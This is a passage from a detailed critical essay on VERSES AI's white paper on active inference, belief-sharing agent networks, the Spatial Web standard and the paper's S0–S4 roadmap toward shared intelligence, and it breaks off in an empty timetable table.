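# "Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles": the VERSES AI white paper

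## Active inference and the Spatial Web before December 2022

*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* is a white paper about the future of artificial intelligence by Karl Friston, Maxwell Ramstead and 18 co-authors at VERSES, a Los Angeles technology company. Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, originated the theory the paper is based on. The paper appeared in December 2022, and a revised version followed in January 2024. Friston and his co-authors expect advanced AI to emerge from networks of people and artificial agents that share beliefs about the world, whereas most accounts describe one giant model. The paper ends with a dated roadmap from present-day systems to what they call shared intelligence.

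VERSES funded all of the work. All twenty authors list the company's research lab as an affiliation, and thirteen also list a university or research institute. The last two authors listed, Dan Mapes and Gabriel René, founded the company. The paper recommends a theory that the company's scientists helped develop and a kind of network standard that its founders had been promoting for three years, though this doesn't make the paper's arguments wrong.

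Active inference is the theory that an agent perceives, learns and acts to raise the evidence for its own model of the world. The Spatial Web is a standard that would give addresses, identities and permissions to people, things, places and software agents.

### Free energy

Active inference starts from a generative model, which is a joint probability distribution over hidden causes, $s$, and the observations they produce, $o$. An agent has only the observations and must infer the causes from them. Its "belief" about the causes is only a probability distribution. The probability the model assigns to the actual observation, $p(o)$, is the model evidence, and its negative logarithm is the surprise.

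Computing $p(o)$ means summing over every way in which the world might have produced the observation, and a realistic model allows far too many. Statisticians get round this by choosing an approximate belief, $q(s)$, and computing a different quantity, the variational free energy:

$$F = \mathrm{KL}[q(s)\,\|\,p(s)] - \mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(o \mid s)]$$

The first term, complexity, measures how far the belief has moved from the prior, $p(s)$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The second term, accuracy, is the average log probability of the observation under the belief. Free energy is complexity minus accuracy. It also equals the surprise plus the KL divergence between the belief and the correct posterior, $p(s \mid o)$, so it is never less than the surprise and equals it only when the belief matches that posterior.

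Friston and colleagues describe someone feeling their way around a large dark room that turns out to hold an elephant. A stripped-down version of that scene shows the arithmetic. There are two hypotheses, "elephant" and "no elephant", each with a prior probability of 0.5. A hand meets something like rough hide, which has a probability of 0.8 if there is an elephant and 0.2 if there is none. The model evidence is then 0.5, and the surprise is 0.693 (in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Here is how three possible beliefs score after the touch:

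| Belief that there is an elephant | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (keep the prior) | 0 | -0.916 | 0.916 |
| 0.8 (the correct posterior) | 0.193 | -0.500 | 0.693 |
| 1.0 (jump to certainty) | 0.693 | -0.223 | 0.916 |

An agent that ignores the touch adds no complexity but explains the touch badly, while one that jumps to certainty explains it well but adds too much complexity by being overconfident. In this symmetrical case, both errors give the same free energy. Free energy falls to the surprise only when the agent adopts the posterior from Bayes' rule.

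The first version of the white paper, under the heading "Model evidence is all you need", wrongly describes variational free energy as an upper bound on model evidence, equal to accuracy minus complexity, which a system then minimizes. Taken literally, such a system would look for the least accurate and most complex belief available. Variational free energy is actually an upper bound on surprise, equal to complexity minus accuracy. The error is a slip, because the next sentence correctly has the system raising accuracy and lowering complexity. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the theory, states the bound correctly, and seven of its eight authors also signed the white paper. The revised version of the white paper changed the passage.

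In active inference, perception lowers free energy by changing beliefs, and learning lowers it more slowly by changing the model's parameters. Action is harder to explain this way because it concerns future observations.

### Where curiosity comes from

To score a plan, $\pi$, the theory uses expected free energy, $G$. One way of writing it is as risk plus ambiguity:

$$G(\pi) = \mathrm{KL}[q(o \mid \pi)\,\|\,\tilde p(o)] + \mathbb{E}_{q(s \mid \pi)}\,\mathrm{H}[p(o \mid s)]$$

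Here $\tilde p(o)$ stands for the agent's preferences, written as a probability distribution, so that wanting an outcome and expecting it of oneself are the same thing in the mathematics. Risk is the gap between the outcomes that the plan would probably bring and the preferred ones. Ambiguity is the uncertainty (the entropy, $\mathrm{H}$) that would remain about the observation even if the agent knew the state of the world. A dark room is ambiguous in this sense, and switching on the light lowers the ambiguity. The same quantity rearranges into minus information gain minus expected value:

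$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(o \mid \pi)}\,\mathrm{KL}[q(s \mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s \mid \pi)] - \mathbb{E}_{q(o \mid \pi)}[\ln \tilde p(o)]$$

Information gain is how much the agent expects the next observation to shift its belief. This term is subtracted in $G$, which the agent minimizes, so the agent seeks information.

Suppose that, before the first touch in the dark room, the person has no preference about what the hand meets. Reaching out will leave the belief in an elephant at either 0.8 or 0.2, and either result provides 0.193 nats of information, while standing still provides none. Reaching out therefore has the lower expected free energy, so the person reaches, even with no promise of a reward. The person would instead stand still if they preferred the outcomes of standing still by a factor of more than about 1.2 (0.193 on the logarithmic scale).

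Friston and colleagues treat this curiosity as a consequence of the theory and call it an "existential imperative". They write that if inference maximizes accuracy while minimizing complexity, "it follows" that an agent should minimize the inaccuracy and complexity it expects from a course of action. Three of their co-authors had already argued that the second claim does not follow from the first.

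Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, worked out what free energy becomes if one simply carries it forward in time. They required that minimizing the new quantity should still pull the belief toward the correct posterior, and that the quantity should still be an upper bound on the surprise to be expected. What they got, the "free energy of the future", differs from $G$ in a single term:

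$$\mathrm{FEF}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_q[\ln q(s \mid o) - \ln \tilde p(o,s)]$$
$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_q[\ln q(s \mid \pi) - \ln \tilde p(o,s)]$$

The free energy of the future is calculated with the belief the agent would hold after the observation, while the expected free energy, $G$, uses the belief it holds beforehand. When Millidge and colleagues split the free energy of the future into its parts, information gain appears as a cost, so an agent that minimizes this quantity pursues its preferences while learning as little as possible. $G$ equals the free energy of the future minus the information gain, so on their analysis, minimizing $G$ encourages exploration because of how $G$ is defined. Free energy is worth minimizing because it is an upper bound on surprise, but $G$ lacks this property. With accurate inference, $G$ lies below the expected surprise, and minimizing $G$ moves it further away.

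Millidge and colleagues accepted curiosity as a design goal and $G$ as a useful score, but proposed replacing $G$ with the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the future it wants. This divergence keeps the information gain and becomes ordinary free energy again once an observation arrives.

Ramstead and colleagues, with Millidge now among them, concede that expected free energy is not a bound on surprise. They derive it instead from the probability of whole paths through time, rather than of momentary states. Given a path of sensory states, the most likely path of actions is one that minimizes expected free energy, "under certain exchangeability conditions". This answers the charge that $G$ has no derivation, but it rests on extra conditions that the white paper's passage on curiosity leaves out. The passage's phrase "it follows" therefore makes the step look much easier than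 specialists consider it.

### Testing the words "first principles"

In "Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles", Friston and colleagues want to start from what intelligence must be, given that intelligent systems exist in a universe like ours, and to deduce its properties from the physics of things that last. Most AI researchers start instead from how intelligence looks to an observer, as in Turing's imitation game.

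"Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles" begins its deduction with boundaries. A thing is distinct from its surroundings because most of the universe does not act on its insides directly. Air temperature, for example, affects the internal organs only through the skin. Such a boundary is called a Markov blanket, a set of states such that, once they are known, the inside carries no further information about the outside. The paper argues that in a changing world a boundary persists only to the extent that something can predict and control the conditions there, and that prediction requires an implicit generative model. To exist as a distinct thing is therefore to gather evidence for one's own model. The paper adopts this process, called self-evidencing, as its definition of intelligence. This definition rests on Friston's free energy principle, the claim that anything that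 persists as a distinct thing can be described as minimizing variational free energy.

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) checked the steps of the argument for the principle on about the simplest systems that could satisfy them, in which variables affect one another linearly and weakly under random noise. They sorted the variables into external, sensory, active and internal ones, so that the internal and external variables affect each other only through the sensory and active ones. Three of the four authors, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, later signed the white paper.

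That wiring does not guarantee a Markov blanket. An internal and an external variable that both respond to the same boundary variable can remain statistically dependent even when the boundary is known. This dependence is negligible when the couplings are very weak, but as they strengthen, it disappears only for particular combinations of values. The derivation also requires the circulating flows that keep a living system away from equilibrium to stay within each group of variables. In the linear case, this forces the couplings between groups to be symmetric and removes the direct links from action to the outside world and from the senses to the inside, a structure that few organisms have.

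Another problem, even where these conditions hold, is that some presentations of the principle wrongly treat the rate at which the most likely state changes as the average of many rates of change. Aguilera and colleagues simulated systems of six variables and found that the trajectory implied by free energy minimization drifted off like a random walk, while the real one did not. The mismatch remained in the most favourable arrangement even when they cut the noise to a hundredth. For weak couplings, the two trajectories agree only if there is no noise and the agent observes its environment without affecting it. The researchers were also dissatisfied with a weaker reading, in which systems minimize free energy only on average. They compared it to saying that a population maximizes its fitness on average, which does little to help a biologist predict what one animal will do next.

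Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), writing from VERSES, replied in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* that these results are "accurate and stand up to rigorous scrutiny" but do not refute the principle. They blamed the confusion about averages on an unfortunate choice of notation in an earlier paper, and denied that the principle needs the two rates to be equal. More importantly for the white paper, they said that the principle does not settle whether systems really minimize free energy or whether we can merely describe them that way. A second comment, *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (Heins and Da Costa, 2022), thanks Aguilera for finding a technical error in an earlier draft.

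Defenders of the free energy principle chose to loosen the definition of a Markov blanket. Raja and colleagues had argued in 2021 that some interesting systems, such as candle flames, have no Markov blanket, so the principle cannot cover everything. Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, accepted that this conclusion would follow but denied that such systems lack blankets. He argued that as the number of dimensions grows, essentially all systems have blankets "in the appropriate sense", which includes soft blankets that do not completely seal off the inside.

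Much of the dispute is about extrapolation. Aguilera and colleagues expect nonlinear and strongly coupled systems to fit worse than their toy systems, while Ramstead expects large systems to fit better. Both could be right, because an approximate Markov blanket is a weaker condition than the exact one in the original derivation. Ramstead and colleagues acknowledge that in some of the more interesting cases the boundary states are not, strictly speaking, Markov blankets.

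Markov blankets also drew a philosophical objection, alongside the mathematical one. They began as a tool for statistical models, where researchers use them to identify which variables can be ignored. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) traced how the same term came to be used for the real boundary between an agent and its world. Baltieri (2021), one of the four authors, explained in a summary under the same title that they call the original, instrumental notion a "Pearl blanket" to distinguish it from the later, seemingly realist one. The objection is that drawing a statistical boundary around an animal does not show that the animal carries a model and makes inferences with it.

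The journal printed the article with about 45 pages of commentaries, several by people who later signed the white paper. Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, disputed the distinction between the two kinds of blanket. Kiefer and Hohwy, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, also challenged the critics' view of blankets. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, argued that the possible interpretations lie on a continuum.

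*On Bayesian Mechanics*, by Ramstead and colleagues, gives the fullest answer to objections to the free energy principle. It compares the principle to the principle of stationary action in physics. The free energy principle is mathematics without specific empirical content, and it can be tested only when someone uses it to model a particular system. It starts from a stipulated definition of a thing. Its most general form, which is stated in terms of paths, does not require a steady state, so the objection that the principle applies only to systems at a steady state does not apply to that form. However, that form gives less detail about how a system moves. Ramstead and colleagues hold that nobody outside a system's Markov blanket could tell whether the system really infers or only looks as if it does. They also accept that the principle covers stones and cannot by itself separate the living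 from the non-living or the conscious from the non-conscious. They consider this generality a virtue.

The generality of the free energy principle may be an advantage in physics, but it is a handicap in an argument about how to build AI. An engineer cannot use a principle that also applies to stones to predict which of two designs will be more intelligent. In the white paper itself, Friston and colleagues cite a result that all "canonical" neural networks minimize free energy, so the principle would also cover much of the technology they hope to improve on. They also grant that active inference does not specify how a particular system should maximize model evidence. "First principles" is a reasonable name for a derivation that starts from a definition of what a thing is, but it is misleading if it suggests that physics determines how to build AI.

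The objections weaken the case for the engineering less than they might seem to. A programmer can write software that holds an explicit generative model, computes $F$ and $G$, and minimizes free energy, whatever is true of cells or candle flames. Aguilera and colleagues similarly argued that theories of this kind do not depend entirely on the mathematical core of the principle, though they draw much of their intellectual and rhetorical support from it. The case for active inference as a technology therefore depends on how well such programs work.

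### The Spatial Web and the company

The other line of work came from business. In 2019 René and Mapes published a book, *The Spatial Web*, about a successor to the World Wide Web that would extend to physical space. In their scheme, a warehouse aisle, a forklift, a worker and a piece of routing software would each have an address, as web pages do now, as well as an identity and machine-readable rules about who may do what and where. A robot arriving at the aisle could look up what the aisle holds, who owns it and whether robots of its type may enter.

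The Spatial Web needs common standards, as the web needed HTML to describe pages and HTTP to move them. The Spatial Web's counterparts to these are a modeling language to describe places and things and a transaction protocol to govern dealings between them. By 2022 a working group at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that issues technical standards, was drafting open standards for the Spatial Web as project P2874.

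The founders used VERSES to build products on this idea, and its research arm brought in active inference. Ramstead's December 2021 reply to Bruineberg and colleagues lists the affiliation "VERSES Labs/Spatial Web Foundation". By April 2022 he and Sakthivadivel were signing as members of the VERSES Research Lab. The company listed its shares on the NEO Exchange in Canada in June 2022, so it already had public shareholders when the white paper came out.

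A practical need connected the theory to the standard. For artificial agents to pass beliefs to one another, each message must indicate what it is about and where it comes from. Friston and colleagues concluded that this requires spatial addressing, and gave the P2874 group's work as their example.

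## What the paper argued: intelligence shared among people and machines

Friston and colleagues begin their argument about AI with other living things: slime molds that navigate surfaces as a group, fungi that carry signals between trees, and embryonic cells that together work out how to build a body. A school of fish can sense which direction is darker, although each fish senses only the brightness where it is. They describe intelligence in nature as nested, because intelligent things tend to consist of smaller things that also have some intelligence. They conclude that AI should grow the same way, by joining agents that each know their own surroundings, "rather than by merely adding more data, parameters, or layers". They expect the most advanced AI to be a network whose nodes include people.

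Heins (2026), one of the white paper's co-authors, modeled the fish school in detail in *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference*. The simulated schools had 4 to 256 fish, which slowed down in dark water and followed their neighbors. No individual fish estimated where the shade was, but larger schools spent more of their time in the dark. Size helped less when Heins switched off the fish's tendency to follow each other. Heins could describe the whole school as making a Bayesian estimate of the direction of the shade.

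The fish simulation supports the claim that groups can know things their members don't. It is weaker evidence for the design Friston and colleagues propose, in which every agent holds explicit beliefs and sends them to others, because the simulated fish do neither. The argument for explicit beliefs therefore has to rest on engineering grounds.

### Beliefs, black boxes and rewards

Friston and colleagues want an AI system to hold explicit beliefs, each with a degree of confidence. They distinguish noise in the data (a blurred pixel), doubt about what caused the data (is this picture a duck or a rabbit?) and doubt about the model itself (what do rabbits look like?). They object that most AI systems in 2022 were "black boxes" that didn't represent these uncertainties explicitly, so users couldn't tell how confident a system was. VERSES's *Executive Summary of “Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence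 from First Principles”*, a plain-language version for the public, goes further and describes ChatGPT as having "no idea if what it is saying is correct".

A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, but these probabilities are about text. It can assign a probability near 1 to the next word in a sentence about an elephant without giving the user a probability that there is an elephant. The complaint is fair about what a user could read from these systems' output, but it doesn't establish that the systems contained no such information.

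The second complaint is that AI researchers had confused intelligence with optimization. Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters to improve a score, whereas forming an exact belief about one variable means summing over all the others. "Optimization in and of itself is not the same as intelligence", Friston and colleagues write. But the variational inference they recommend replaces that sum with an optimization problem, and they hold that model evidence is the only thing an agent needs to optimize. Their disagreement with AI researchers is therefore about what to optimize.

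In the white paper, reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to maximize its expected total reward, is a special case of active inference. Its agent has a very precise preference for one outcome, called reward, and hardly any preference among the rest. An active inference agent can have preferences of many strengths, such as a strong one against being eaten and a weak one for coffee over tea.

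This makes reinforcement learning sound narrower than it is. Preferences enter the expected free energy through the term $\mathbb{E}_q[\ln \tilde p(o)]$. If one defines a reward as $r(o) = \ln \tilde p(o)$, that term is the expected reward, and a reward function can score coffee at 2, tea at 1.9 and being eaten at minus a million. Active inference adds the information gain term. A Bayesian reinforcement learner explores because what it learns may earn it more reward later, while an active inference agent values information even if no reward will follow.

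Friston and his co-authors also expect the penalty on complexity to let agents learn from less data and run without the usual large numbers of graphics processors. They support this partly with Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum amount of energy needed to erase information. Real computers use far more than that minimum, so the principle gives little reason to expect one method to use less energy than another.

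### Six people and an elephant

You are now in the dark room from the previous section with five friends, all standing in different places and calling out what you feel. The group works out that there is an elephant faster than one person could, because the evidence comes in all at once. This works only if all six people have "elephant" among their hypotheses, expect an elephant to feel roughly the same way, and use words in similar ways. Someone who had never heard of elephants could report a rough hide but could make little of a friend's report of a trunk. Friston and colleagues call what the friends have in common a shared generative model.

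"Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles" uses a factor graph to turn the scene into a computer architecture. Each factor is a belief, such as what an object is or where it is, and multiplying the factors together gives the whole model. The links between factors carry the messages that update them. In the proposed architecture, one vast graph is divided into many subgraphs, each of which is an agent. Messages within a subgraph are the agent's own inference, and messages between subgraphs are communication, which is possible wherever two agents hold copies of the same factor. In principle, any agent could then learn from anything another agent observes.

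Each message has to include sufficient statistics (the numbers that fully specify a probability distribution), the factor they describe, and where the message came from. In the dark room, a message might read "elephant 0.8, no elephant 0.2", with one label showing that it concerns what is in the room and another showing that it came from the friend by the north wall. No agent can attend to everything, so each one selects the messages it expects to be most informative.

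Small simulations support the basic idea. In *Generative models, linguistic communication and active inference* (2020), two artificial agents asked and answered questions, and their beliefs converged even when they started with different priors. In *Federated inference and belief sharing*, Friston, Parr and colleagues (2024) simulated three sentinels sitting back to back, each able to see about a third of the horizon, while a visitor that might be a predator circled them. The third sentinel saw the visitor only at the fifth time step, but when the sentinels broadcast their beliefs, it had located the visitor by the third time step.

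In 2022 Friston and colleagues wrote that the science of communication between AIs was "in its infancy" and imagined agents passing on a "thought" as a vector rather than in words. *Stream of Belief* (2026) describes a method of this kind. Each agent produces a fixed-size block of continuous tokens, updates it after reading the other agents' blocks, then refines it alone for several rounds. The blocks are beliefs only in a loose sense, since they include no explicit probability for a named hypothesis.

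### Counting the same touch twice

Suppose the friends start with even odds, and each touch favors the elephant by 4 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds from independent evidence, so six independent touches give $4^6$, or 4,096 to 1. If only three people touched anything and the other three are repeating what they heard, the true odds are $4^3$, or 64 to 1. A group that treats all six reports as independent puts its chance of error at 1 in 4,097 when the chance is really 1 in 65.

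This can go wrong even if nobody repeats what anyone else said. Suppose all six heard the same rumor before they went in, and it favored an elephant by 4 to 1. Each of them can then honestly report odds of 4 to 1 without having touched anything.

| What the six people have to go on | Odds if the group multiplies all six beliefs | Correct odds |
|---|---|---|
| Six independent touches | 4,096 to 1 | 4,096 to 1 |
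| Three independent touches and three repeats | 4,096 to 1 | 64 to 1 |
| One shared rumor and no touches | 4,096 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| One shared rumor and six independent touches | 16,777,216 to 1 | 16,384 to 1 |

Friston, Parr and colleagues knew of the danger and designed their sentinels not to hear themselves. This prevents a sentinel from counting its own call, but it doesn't remove a prior that all three share. The researchers describe the result as something like a "hive mind", in which agents take on each other's priors as well as each other's evidence.

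Researchers at VERSES later demonstrated the harm in *Belief sharing* (Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2024), where agents looked for an object on a network of locations, using a detector that was right 80% of the time. In one run, the researchers gave two agents a slight prior belief that the object was at one of two places and kept them from gathering evidence about it. The agents told each other what they believed and grew increasingly confident. In another run, four agents began with a strong, false belief about one location. All of them eventually went there but still couldn't rule it out, because the others' messages outweighed their own detector readings.

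Çatal and colleagues propose that agents send only the likelihood, which is what the latest observation implies about the object, and leave out the prior. This removed both problems in the same simulations. Across all possible starting positions, though, agents that shared likelihoods found the object about as often as those that shared whole beliefs, and both did better than agents that didn't communicate. Whether sharing whole beliefs causes problems therefore depends on where the agents' beliefs start.

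Wu, Imani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Fusion and Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Robot Active Inference*, give the general correction. If $n$ robots start from a common belief $q_G$ and then update it separately to $q_1, \dots, q_n$, the correct pooled belief is

$$q \propto \frac{\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i}{q_G^{\,n-1}}$$

The division removes the extra copies of the shared belief. In the last row of the table, each person holds odds of 16 to 1 after the rumor and a touch, so the combined odds are $16^6 / 4^5$, or 16,384 to 1. Sending only the new evidence has the same effect and is safer when messages arrive late.

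Neither method detects when the three friends pass off a repeated report as a new one. Doing so requires each message to include its history. In *Mesh Inference*, Xu (2026), of the company SYM.BOT, treats the white paper as the leading statement of the belief-sharing vision and proposes that agents exchange observations instead of beliefs. Each new observation gets an identifier that it keeps when other agents forward it, and no agent accepts the same identifier twice. The group in the dark room would then count three touches and arrive at 64 to 1. Xu proves that the network reaches the same answer as a central computer, but only for linear models with Gaussian noise.

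Identifiers can't help when separate observations share a cause. Two people who each feel the same rolled-up carpet will both mistake it for something else, even though neither copied the other. Heins found this kind of dependence in the fish model, since fish that swim together sample similar water. Even with a correction for that, the estimates became overconfident as schools grew. In schools of 128, the squared error averaged 2.98 times what the estimates' stated uncertainty implied.

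Friston and colleagues say that selecting the most informative message is "in principle" a solved problem, though they concede in a footnote that echo chambers can form when agents prefer certain kinds of partners. The research behind the footnote is more troubling. In *Epistemic Communities under Active Inference* (Albarracin, Demekas and colleagues, 2022), simulated agents read posts about two competing ideas and choose whose posts to read next. They look for information, as the theory says they should, but they also believe that like-minded neighbors are more reliable. When an agent had two neighbors who always contradicted each other, it tended to side with whichever it had read first, and then mostly kept reading that one.

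An agent can follow the recommended rule and still end up in an echo chamber, because it judges information gain by its own model, which may be wrong about whom to trust. Albarracin and colleagues put the mistaken belief in by hand, so their model shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how common it is. They also found that expecting neighbors' opinions to change quickly counteracted this, because agents with that expectation kept going back to the neighbors they disagreed with.

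Work from outside active inference suggests the same. *Coherent belief and opinion propagation produces more echo chambers* (2026) compares simulated networks whose agents exchange only opinions with networks whose agents also exchange beliefs. Adding beliefs produced more echo chambers. Requiring each agent's opinions to fit its beliefs produced even more belief echo chambers, but they were smaller.

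Curious agents can also all end up exploring the same place. If all six friends share one belief and each touches whatever part looks most informative, all six will touch the trunk. Wu and colleagues prove that no way of combining the reports afterward can recover what the group failed to explore. They have robots commit to plans one at a time and announce the evidence they expect to collect, so that the next robot can look elsewhere. If the calculations are exact, this guarantees at least half the information that the best joint plan would provide.

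These are all problems for the white paper's proposal as stated, and several now have good solutions. Most of the solutions require messages to carry more information than the white paper specified, such as which evidence is new and where it first came from.

### From an origin to an address

The white paper's third requirement, that a message state its origin, is therefore sound but limited. Friston and colleagues then compare artificial agents to groups of neurons, which receive "spatially addressed inputs" from other parts of the brain, and conclude that a synthetic network "calls for spatial addressing". For this they turn to the standards that the P2874 working group was drafting. VERSES calls the two parts of these standards the hyper-spatial modeling language (HSML) and the hyper-spatial transaction protocol (HSTP).

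The conclusion doesn't follow, because identifying a message's origin requires only a unique identifier, such as a serial number or a cryptographic key. Xu tracks every observation to its source without using places. Friston, Parr and colleagues, again including Ramstead, say that their model doesn't strictly need a space to tell its agents apart. An address also wouldn't have kept the six friends from double counting, because someone at the north wall could give an address and still repeat a neighbor's report.

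Friston and colleagues omit a better argument for location, which is that it helps a listener judge whether reports overlap. Two people standing a hand's width apart are probably touching the same leg, so a listener who knows where they stand can give their reports less weight. Heins corrects for overlapping evidence this way, by treating fish as more correlated the closer they are to each other. Robots and vehicles also need common coordinates to recognize that two messages concern the same object.

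That is a good reason to include positions in messages about physical things. It doesn't apply to a question such as whether a contract is valid, which has no useful location. The authors may have meant "spatial" to cover abstract spaces too, since they use the prefix "hyper-" and ask for addresses that computers can easily turn into vectors. But if so, almost any index counts as spatial, and the argument no longer favors P2874 over other standards.

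### Individuality, power and sympathy

Friston and colleagues begin the ethics section by arguing that a network of people and machines must protect individuality, both for moral reasons and because the network could not work otherwise. Each person has had a unique life and so knows something that nobody else does. For this reason, they reject the ant colony, whose members are replaceable, as a model for the network.

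The elephant example supports part of this, since six people who all touch the same leg add little to what one of them knows. But it is a reason to value people as sources of evidence, so two people with nearly the same experience would be worth less to the network than two strangers. A network could also spy on everyone while keeping their perspectives distinct.

The white paper's hope that agents will keep their individuality is also in some tension with its picture of them as parts of one large graph. Friston, Parr and colleagues point out that passing beliefs directly from one agent to another "dissolves the notion of an individual agent", because the theory defines an agent by the boundary that such messages would cross. Their agents communicate through observations instead, as people do when they speak. The white paper needs the same change if its agents are to remain individuals.

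Friston and colleagues expect explicit models to be easier to audit because an inspector can query a model's beliefs and trace how it reached them. This is plausible for a model with a few dozen states that a person has named. If a model learned millions of states for itself, an inspector could still read their values but might not know what most of the states represented.

"Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles" also warns that biased data will produce biased systems whatever the technology, that a shared network of people and machines needs protection against abuses of power, and that "narrowly technical means" will not be enough without regulation and social norms. The sharing mechanism could itself be abused. In the sentinel simulations, agents with more precise beliefs have more influence over the others. If five of the six friends honestly report odds of 4 to 1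 against an elephant, their combined odds are 1,024 to 1 against, and the sixth can overrule them by claiming higher odds that there is one. Çatal and colleagues assumed honest agents and left deception to future work.

In the white paper, Friston and colleagues treat alignment, the problem of making an AI system's values fit human ones, as a matter of "sympathetic" intelligence. They mean that agents share parts of their generative models, can take each other's perspective, and understand the world similarly enough to coordinate. They also say that shared goals come from shared generative models.

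An agent's preferences, $\tilde p(o)$, belong to its generative model, so two agents with identical models would want the same kinds of outcome, each for itself. But the proposal is for agents to share only some factors of their models, and it doesn't require preferences to be among them. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, Pitliya et al. (2025) built agents that reason about each other, for example to avoid a collision. Their agent uses the other's preferences to predict what the other will do, then scores its own plans by its own preferences, and they note that the two sets may differ. The other's preferences have no weight of their own in that score. A designer could add them, but that would be a separate decision about values, because an agent that gets better at understanding another's preferences doesn't thereby adopt them and could use what it learns to harm the other.

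The ethics section ends optimistically, with the human body as a model of many intelligences working together in balance. But balance doesn't require cooperation. Foxes and hares can live in a stable balance even though foxes eat hares. The cells of a body have a reason to cooperate because they mostly live or die together, and people and machines on a network may not have that reason.

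## The roadmap, its shortened timetable and its first readers, 2022 to 2024

Friston and colleagues close the white paper with a roadmap of five stages, S0 to S4, from the AI of 2022 to a "planetary-scale" superintelligence. They put the last stage 16 years away in the first version, of December 2022, and 8 years away in the revised version, of January 2024.

### The five stages

S0, or systemic intelligence, is the AI of 2022. It maps inputs to outputs to optimize a score. Friston and colleagues give deep learning and Bayesian reinforcement learning as examples.

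S1, or sentient intelligence, is active inference in its basic form, in which an agent seeks both information and preferred outcomes. Friston and colleagues explain in a footnote that "sentient" means only "responsive to sensory impressions" and that they aren't claiming consciousness. They had reason to be careful, because earlier in 2022 a Google engineer had started a controversy by calling the company's language model LaMDA sentient. The *Research Roadmap* on VERSES's website defines the word more narrowly: a sentient agent acts as though it had beliefs about what its actions will lead it to sense. This is an improvement, because the footnote's definition would also include a smoke alarm.

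At S2, sophisticated intelligence, the agent predicts how an action would change its own beliefs, as well as what the action would bring about. Suppose the person in the dark room may touch once and must then shout either "elephant" or "no elephant". The touch points to the right answer 80% of the time, as before. Any plan that fixes the shout in advance, such as "touch, then shout 'elephant'", is right half the time. A sophisticated agent works out that the touch will leave its belief that there is an elephant at either 0.8 or 0.2, and plans to shout accordingly, so it is right 80% of the time. An S1 agent might also touch, because it values information, but it wouldn't have worked out beforehand how to use the result.

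Friston and colleagues equate S2 with artificial general intelligence (AGI) "in the popular narrative about the progress of AI". But S2 is a way of planning, while AGI usually means a level of ability. A program could plan this way perfectly in a two-room maze and be unable to do anything else.

The line between the stages is also blurry. An S1 agent already seeks information gain, so it predicts what it will believe at least one step ahead. A Bayesian reinforcement learner can plan over its own future beliefs too, but Friston and colleagues place it at S0.

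At S3, sympathetic (or sapient) intelligence, an agent uses sophisticated planning to model its users and other AIs. Through them it comes to recognize its own attention and dispositions, which Friston and colleagues call "a kind of minimal selfhood". The agent needs a theory of mind, the ability to represent what someone else believes or wants. S4, shared (or super) intelligence, is the collective that forms when S3 agents coordinate with each other and with people. Friston and colleagues say it corresponds "roughly speaking" to artificial superintelligence, but they expect it to come from dense interactions across a network.

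On its website, VERSES explains the order of the stages by working backward from shared intelligence. It says this needs agents that can take a human's perspective, which requires reasoning about possible futures, which in turn builds on the basic agent of S1. That order is plausible for the kind of network the company wants, but it isn't a general rule. In Heins's simulation, fish combine what they sense without planning, so some kinds of collective intelligence could arrive before S2 and S3.

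### Two tables, thirteen months apart

Friston and colleagues rate each stage at four levels of implementation. They took the idea from technology readiness levels, which NASA and the European Commission use to judge how close an invention is to practical use. At the first level, theory, the mathematics exists. The second, proof of principle, is software that runs the mathematics, usually on an ordinary computer. The third, deployment at scale, is efficient use in a real setting, such as robotics. The fourth, biomimetic hardware, consists of machines, such as photonic ones, that avoid the bottleneck of moving data between a separate memory and processor.

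The ratings are "established", "provisional" and "aspirational", and some cells are blank. In the table below, an arrow marks a change between the first version and the revised one.

| Stage | Theory | Proof of principle | Deployment at scale | Biomimetic hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | established | established | provisional | aspirational → provisional |
| S2 | established | provisional → established | aspirational → provisional | blank |
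| S3 | provisional → established | aspirational → provisional | blank → provisional | blank |
| S4 | provisional → established | aspirational | blank → aspirational | blank |

The revised version raised six ratings, filled in two that had been blank, and lowered none. It also added a row for S0, with the timeframe "now".

The paper gives little evidence for these upgrades. In the first version, every rating above "aspirational" had at least one citation. In the revised version, four "provisional" ratings have none: hardware for S1, deployment for S2, and both proof of principle and deployment for S3. The S3 deployment rating is the most surprising, since Friston and colleagues had left that cell blank thirteen months earlier.

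The upgraded ratings that do have citations rely on old work. The proof of principle for S2 went from "provisional" to "established" on the basis of the same 2017 paper about message passing in the brain. That paper is older than the 2020 and 2021 papers that Friston and colleagues cite for the idea of sophisticated planning. The 2021 paper includes simulations and would have been better support, but they could have used it in 2022 too. Both versions base the theory of S3 on the 2020 simulation of two agents asking and answering questions.

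For S4, Friston and colleagues added two citations, both to work from 2022 or earlier. The two they already had were a 2015 model of how cells find their places in a body and a study by Albarracin and colleagues in which simulated agents could end up in echo chambers. The echo chamber result shows a risk of shared intelligence as much as it supports the idea.

If S2 is AGI and its proof of principle is established, then the revised table, taken literally, implies that someone has already written a working AGI program. Friston and colleagues presumably didn't mean that, which is another reason to doubt that S2 is AGI.

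The timeframes changed even more than the ratings. Here they are with calendar dates, counting from the publication of each version.

| Stage | First version | Date | Revised version | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
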